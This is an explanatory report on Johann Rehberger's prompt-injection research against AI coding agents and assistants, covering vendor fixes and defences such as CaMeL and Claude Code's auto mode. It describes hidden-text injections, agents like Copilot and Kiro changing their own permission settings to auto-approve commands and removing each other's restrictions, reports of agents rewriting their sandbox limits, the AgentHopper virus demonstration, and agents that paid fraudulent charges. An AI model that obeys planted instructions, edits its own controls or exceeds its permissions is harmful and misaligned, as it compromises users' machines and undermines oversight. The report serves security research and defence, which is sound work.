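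In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured the effect on five OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not on Gemini. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Across all conditions, the three Claude models followed the hidden instruction in 49% to 71% of cases when they could run code, and in at most 17% when they could not. A model that can run code can write a small program to decode the hidden instruction.

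Those averages include many tests in which the model had been given hints about the hidden text. Without hints, the rate was at most 11% with code execution and about 1% without it. An attacker who controls only a document would normally have to work without hints. The OpenAI models almost never followed instructions written in tag characters. This fits Rehberger's remark about filtering, although Graves suspects the cause is how the models split text into tokens. But when GPT-5.2 had hints and tools, it followed a different kind of invisible text about 70% of the time, and a filter for tag characters alone would miss that kind.

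### Agents that changed their own permissions

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, needed the user's approval to run a command but not to write files in the project folder, including one that held its own settings. Planted text could make Copilot change those settings to approve all its tools automatically, which Rehberger calls "YOLO mode", and then run any command on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the result as full compromise of the system.

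The approval prompt worked as designed, but it didn't stop the attack because the agent could change the setting that controlled it. Amp and Kiro, AWS's code editor, had similar flaws because they could edit the files that defined which tools and commands they were allowed to use.

GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also found that outside text could lead Copilot Chat to leak information or run code. The Stack reported that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks better than the other models, but that he could still trick it reliably. When Microsoft released its fix for the settings flaw, there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in real attacks. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation and rated the potential technical impact as total.

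On a computer with several agents, each agent must be kept from changing the others' settings as well as its own. Rehberger showed that Copilot could change Claude Code's configuration and Claude Code could change Copilot's, so each could remove the other's restrictions. He found it hard to get this fixed because vendors usually care only about their own agent.

### How the vendors responded

| Product and flaw | What happened |
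|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use, obeying a web page | Anthropic closed the report as informative |
| Claude Code, data leak | Reported 26 May 2025, fixed by 6 June, CVE-2025-55284 |
| Amazon Q, code execution | Reported 5 July 2025, fixed 17 July, advisory 7 October, no CVE |
| Amazon Q, data leak | Fixed 29 July 2025, same advisory, no CVE |
| AWS Kiro, own settings | Fixed 1 August 2025 for one of its two modes, same advisory |
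| GitHub Copilot, own settings | Fixed 12 August 2025, CVE-2025-53773 |
| Gemini, invisible text | Reported 22 February 2024, not addressed in the model or API by the talk |

Anthropic and AWS each fixed a serious flaw in under two weeks, which is fast for any software. But AWS didn't publish an advisory for customers until almost twelve weeks after the first Amazon Q fix, and the advisory had no CVE, the public identifier that companies use to check whether they run vulnerable software. AWS did assign CVEs to two later issues. One of them, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), again involved commands in a project's configuration files, which could run automatically once the user had marked the project as trusted.

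The fix for Kiro is limited. AWS's advisory says that Kiro now asks for confirmation in Supervised mode, but does not say that it does so in Autopilot mode.

Rehberger told an audience member that attackers could not get around the fixes by rewording their text, according to heise online. That is plausible for the Claude Code, Amazon Q and Copilot fixes, because a changed list or an approval step works the same way whatever text the model receives. The models remained open to injection, so an attacker could still look for another tool that ran without approval.

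### AgentHopper

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, several popular coding agents had unpatched flaws that let attackers run code by planting text. Rehberger wondered whether somebody could combine these flaws into a virus, so he built AgentHopper, a small program meant to show that one piece of planted text could compromise different agents and spread between developers through shared code. He compares it to the viruses that once spread on swapped floppy disks.

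Because Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro each had a different flaw, Rehberger wrote the planted text so that each agent would follow only the part meant for it. He had Google's Gemini CLI write much of the program, and he writes in Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* that the ease of this gave him "a bit the chills".

To keep it from escaping, he added a safety switch that asked for his approval before the program touched each code repository. He also restricted which internet addresses could download it. He published the project only after the vendors had patched all four flaws.

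The demonstration shows that planted text could compromise an agent, and that the program could then place a copy of that text where another developer's agent would read it. The claim in the CCC abstract is only that the flaws "could have led to an AI Virus", and the demonstration supports that claim for the short period when they were open. Amazon Q's fix on 17 July removed one of the four routes for anyone who had updated, and the Copilot fix followed less than four weeks later.

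It is much less clear how far such a virus would have spread. Rehberger approved each step in repositories he controlled, so he did not measure how often the text would work on strangers' machines or how soon somebody would notice it. He points out that a passphrase on a developer's keys, or GitHub rules against unreviewed changes, could stop the virus from spreading. But developers who switch off approval prompts recreate much of the original weakness, even in patched products. And where a company runs coding agents automatically on every code change, the virus could run without anyone opening the infected project. Rehberger says it could then become a worm, a program that spreads without any user action.

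The research group CleverHans has since built an AI-driven worm in a controlled environment. The worm uses small, free models to find and exploit weaknesses in each machine it reaches. This makes self-spreading AI malware more credible, but the worm attacks ordinary computers and networks, so it is not evidence that planted text would spread widely among coding agents.

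## Which defences he recommends and whether a complete fix is possible

Rehberger's advice became stricter between the two talks. In 2023 he mostly told developers how to make a chatbot harder to misuse, while in 2025 he told organisations to plan for an agent that an attacker already controls.

| | 2023, chatbots | 2025, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Text going in | Filter it and limit its length | Expect some hostile text to get through |
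| Text coming out | Don't trust it, and have a second model check it | Put all security controls after it |
| Actions | Grant few permissions and keep a human in the loop | Turn off automatic approval and run the agent in a sandbox |
| Data | Block image leaks with a Content Security Policy | Keep secrets off developers' machines |

Most of Rehberger's 2023 advice was on one slide, where he also wrote that there was "no discrete deterministic solution" and might never be one. A deterministic control gives the same result every time, however the attacker words the text. The point about human approval comes from the outline he sent to CCC before the talk.

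The slide did not rank these defences. A filter or a second model is meant to detect an attack, but the second model has to read the same hostile text, which may mislead it too. Limited permissions and a Content Security Policy work regardless of how the attack is worded. Limited permissions reduce the damage after an attack has misled the first model. Google's Content Security Policy for Bard failed because it allowed too many addresses.

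A year later, in *Trust No AI*, Rehberger gave more specific advice on approval, recommending that an application show the user each action, and the data it will use, before taking it. He counted reading private data as a sensitive action, because an attacker can leak whatever the model has read.

According to heise online, Rehberger told the 2025 audience, "The model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model". In his CCC slides, he advises treating agents as potential malicious insiders. Companies already have ways to limit what a dishonest employee can do, such as narrow access rights and logs, and they can apply these to an agent without knowing whether anyone has hijacked it. This is the "assume breach" approach, in which designers assume that an attacker already controls the model.

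He also recommended cloud agents over local ones because they are better isolated. This isolation protects the developer's own computer, but his attacks on Devin had shown that it does not protect the keys a customer gives the agent.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Rehberger bases his argument that no complete fix exists on a comparison with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can write text that changes the query, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

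Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling the slots, so it treats anything in a slot as a value to look up or store. Rehberger pointed out in *Trust No AI* that developers can get precise guidance like this for SQL injection but not for prompt injection.

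The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller version of the argument, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, three weeks before the 2025 talk. David C explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model does not, even if developers label the data or train the model to give instructions priority. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises against using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

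David C thanks Rehberger for discussions, so the two are not fully independent sources. The argument still holds for current models. It is less certain to hold for every future design, since somebody could build a model that receives instructions and data through separate channels.

Even a dependable fix would not end the problem quickly. David C says attackers have used SQL injection for nearly 30 years. The attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches.

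### What a good filter can do

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100. The chance that it stops every one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A filter that stops 99.9% would reduce this to about 10%, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would be back at 63%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts rarely are. If the attacker sends the same text 100 times, a filter that catches the first copy will probably catch the others. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Once the text gets past the filter, the model must still follow it and the application must still act on it. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice them early.

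A second filter helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two independent filters that each catch 99% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000, so an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of getting through. Filters built on similar models are likely to miss some of the same attacks, so the real gain would be smaller.

A second model can still do very well in tests. *PromptArmor* (2025), which describes a checking method, not the security company of that name, used GPT-4.1 to screen content before an agent read it. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks using material that sometimes contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defence and 0% with the checker. This is good evidence that a checker is worth having, but AgentDojo is a fixed test set, and a real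 attacker can keep trying new wording.

### Preventing an injection and preventing its consequences

Rehberger's statement that no deterministic solution exists applies to the model. No known method guarantees that a model will ignore planted text, but ordinary software around the model can guarantee that the text won't lead to certain actions. So Rehberger could say in 2025 that rewording an attack would not defeat the vendors' fixes, while still calling the underlying problem unsolved.

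Each of those fixes closed one route of attack. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more general design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one to plan and one to read untrusted content. If a user asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to an address given in a colleague's message, the first model plans the task and the second reads the message.

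1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the address and sends the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the message to a second, quarantined model that cannot direct the plan and only supplies the address.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before sending the notes, it checks these labels against the security rules.

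Hostile text in the message never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a step that forwards the rest of the inbox. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can only change a value within the plan, and that CaMeL uses the labels to control what happens to that value. If the rules don't allow the notes to go to that address, the interpreter blocks the email.

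According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, which included marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. The loss of usefulness was comparatively modest, and the paper predicts it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program instead of choosing a tool.

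A sandbox that allows email cannot distinguish an ordinary message from one carrying stolen data. CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends combining it with a sandbox. The paper also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of that language make strong guarantees about data flow hard to prove.

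The protection depends on the quality of the rules. Even with good rules, if the user asks for a summary of a hostile document, the quarantined model can produce a false one, as in Rehberger's Google Docs demonstration. Coding agents are probably harder to protect than office assistants, because they often choose the next step after reading an error message or an unfamiliar file. A plan written in advance limits their ability to do this.

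Controls outside the model can also fail if the agent can change them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk by Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security, a contributor to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, and that some agents had rewritten the limits of their own sandboxes. Rehberger had shown similar failures in Claude Code and Copilot, so his advice to isolate agents works only if the agents cannot change the settings that isolate them.

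### How much human approval is worth

Rehberger recommended human approval in 2023, and in 2025 he told companies to disable the modes that skip it. But in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier resembles the second-model check on Rehberger's 2023 slide.

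Anthropic argues that people approve almost everything, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The drop during a session still fits what security people call approval fatigue.

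Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The comparison supports auto mode, but less strongly than the controlled study does.

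The figures are a problem for Rehberger's advice if a company follows it by asking developers to approve every command, because a person who clicks through dozens of prompts a day provides little protection. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people do seem to pay attention when asked about something substantial. This favours the narrower advice in *Trust No AI*, which recommends requiring approval for sensitive operations. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

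Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is more mixed. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The result therefore mainly shows that the models resisted these particular attacks. The effect of an automatic reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time without one and just under 6% with one.

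Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. At a 7% miss rate, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic fairly warns against applying the 7% to normal use, but the figure is relevant to anyone who expects a determined attacker. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

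Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack that ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts despite the classifier, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. By his account, the company described auto mode as a convenience, with a best-effort classifier that does not guarantee security.

Rehberger tested three variants five times each, so the success rate is only approximate. Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed malicious instructions from the website. The 720 failed attempts tested a different kind of attack, so the finding does not contradict them, but it does show that a classifier can perform perfectly on one kind and badly on another. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting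 their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them, which limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

### The normalization of deviance

In December 2025 Rehberger published an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, about why companies accept such risks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed completely.

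Rehberger sees the same pattern in AI. According to Willison's (2025) summary of the essay, companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their checks and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. In the 2025 talk, Rehberger's main example was the growing acceptance of agents that can run any command on a developer's machine. The paper version of the CCC talk adds that companies are shifting responsibility to users, which fits how Anthropic closed the Claude Computer Use report, by pointing to a disclaimer.

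Anthropic's later figures suggest that users have also become less cautious. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Auto mode could make these users safer by adding a check that many of them didn't have.

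The weakness of Rehberger's argument is that any quiet period can be read as growing complacency, when it may also mean that the defences are working or that criminals have easier ways to make money. Willison shares Rehberger's concern, but asked whether anyone would care without headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm.

By mid-2026, the security company Zscaler had found two real campaigns targeting AI agents, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In both, attackers pushed their websites up the search rankings and hid instructions for AI agents in the pages. One site posed as documentation for a programming library, with instructions to buy a $3 licence key using cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions to treat it as the genuine site.

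Zscaler tested its own agent against the sites with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when it could compare the two.

These campaigns show that criminals, as well as researchers, now plant instructions for agents. They are weak evidence of large losses, because Zscaler's tests measured which models would pay, not how many agents had paid. A user who clicks through approval prompts might not notice a charge as small as $3. Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026, and in August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.
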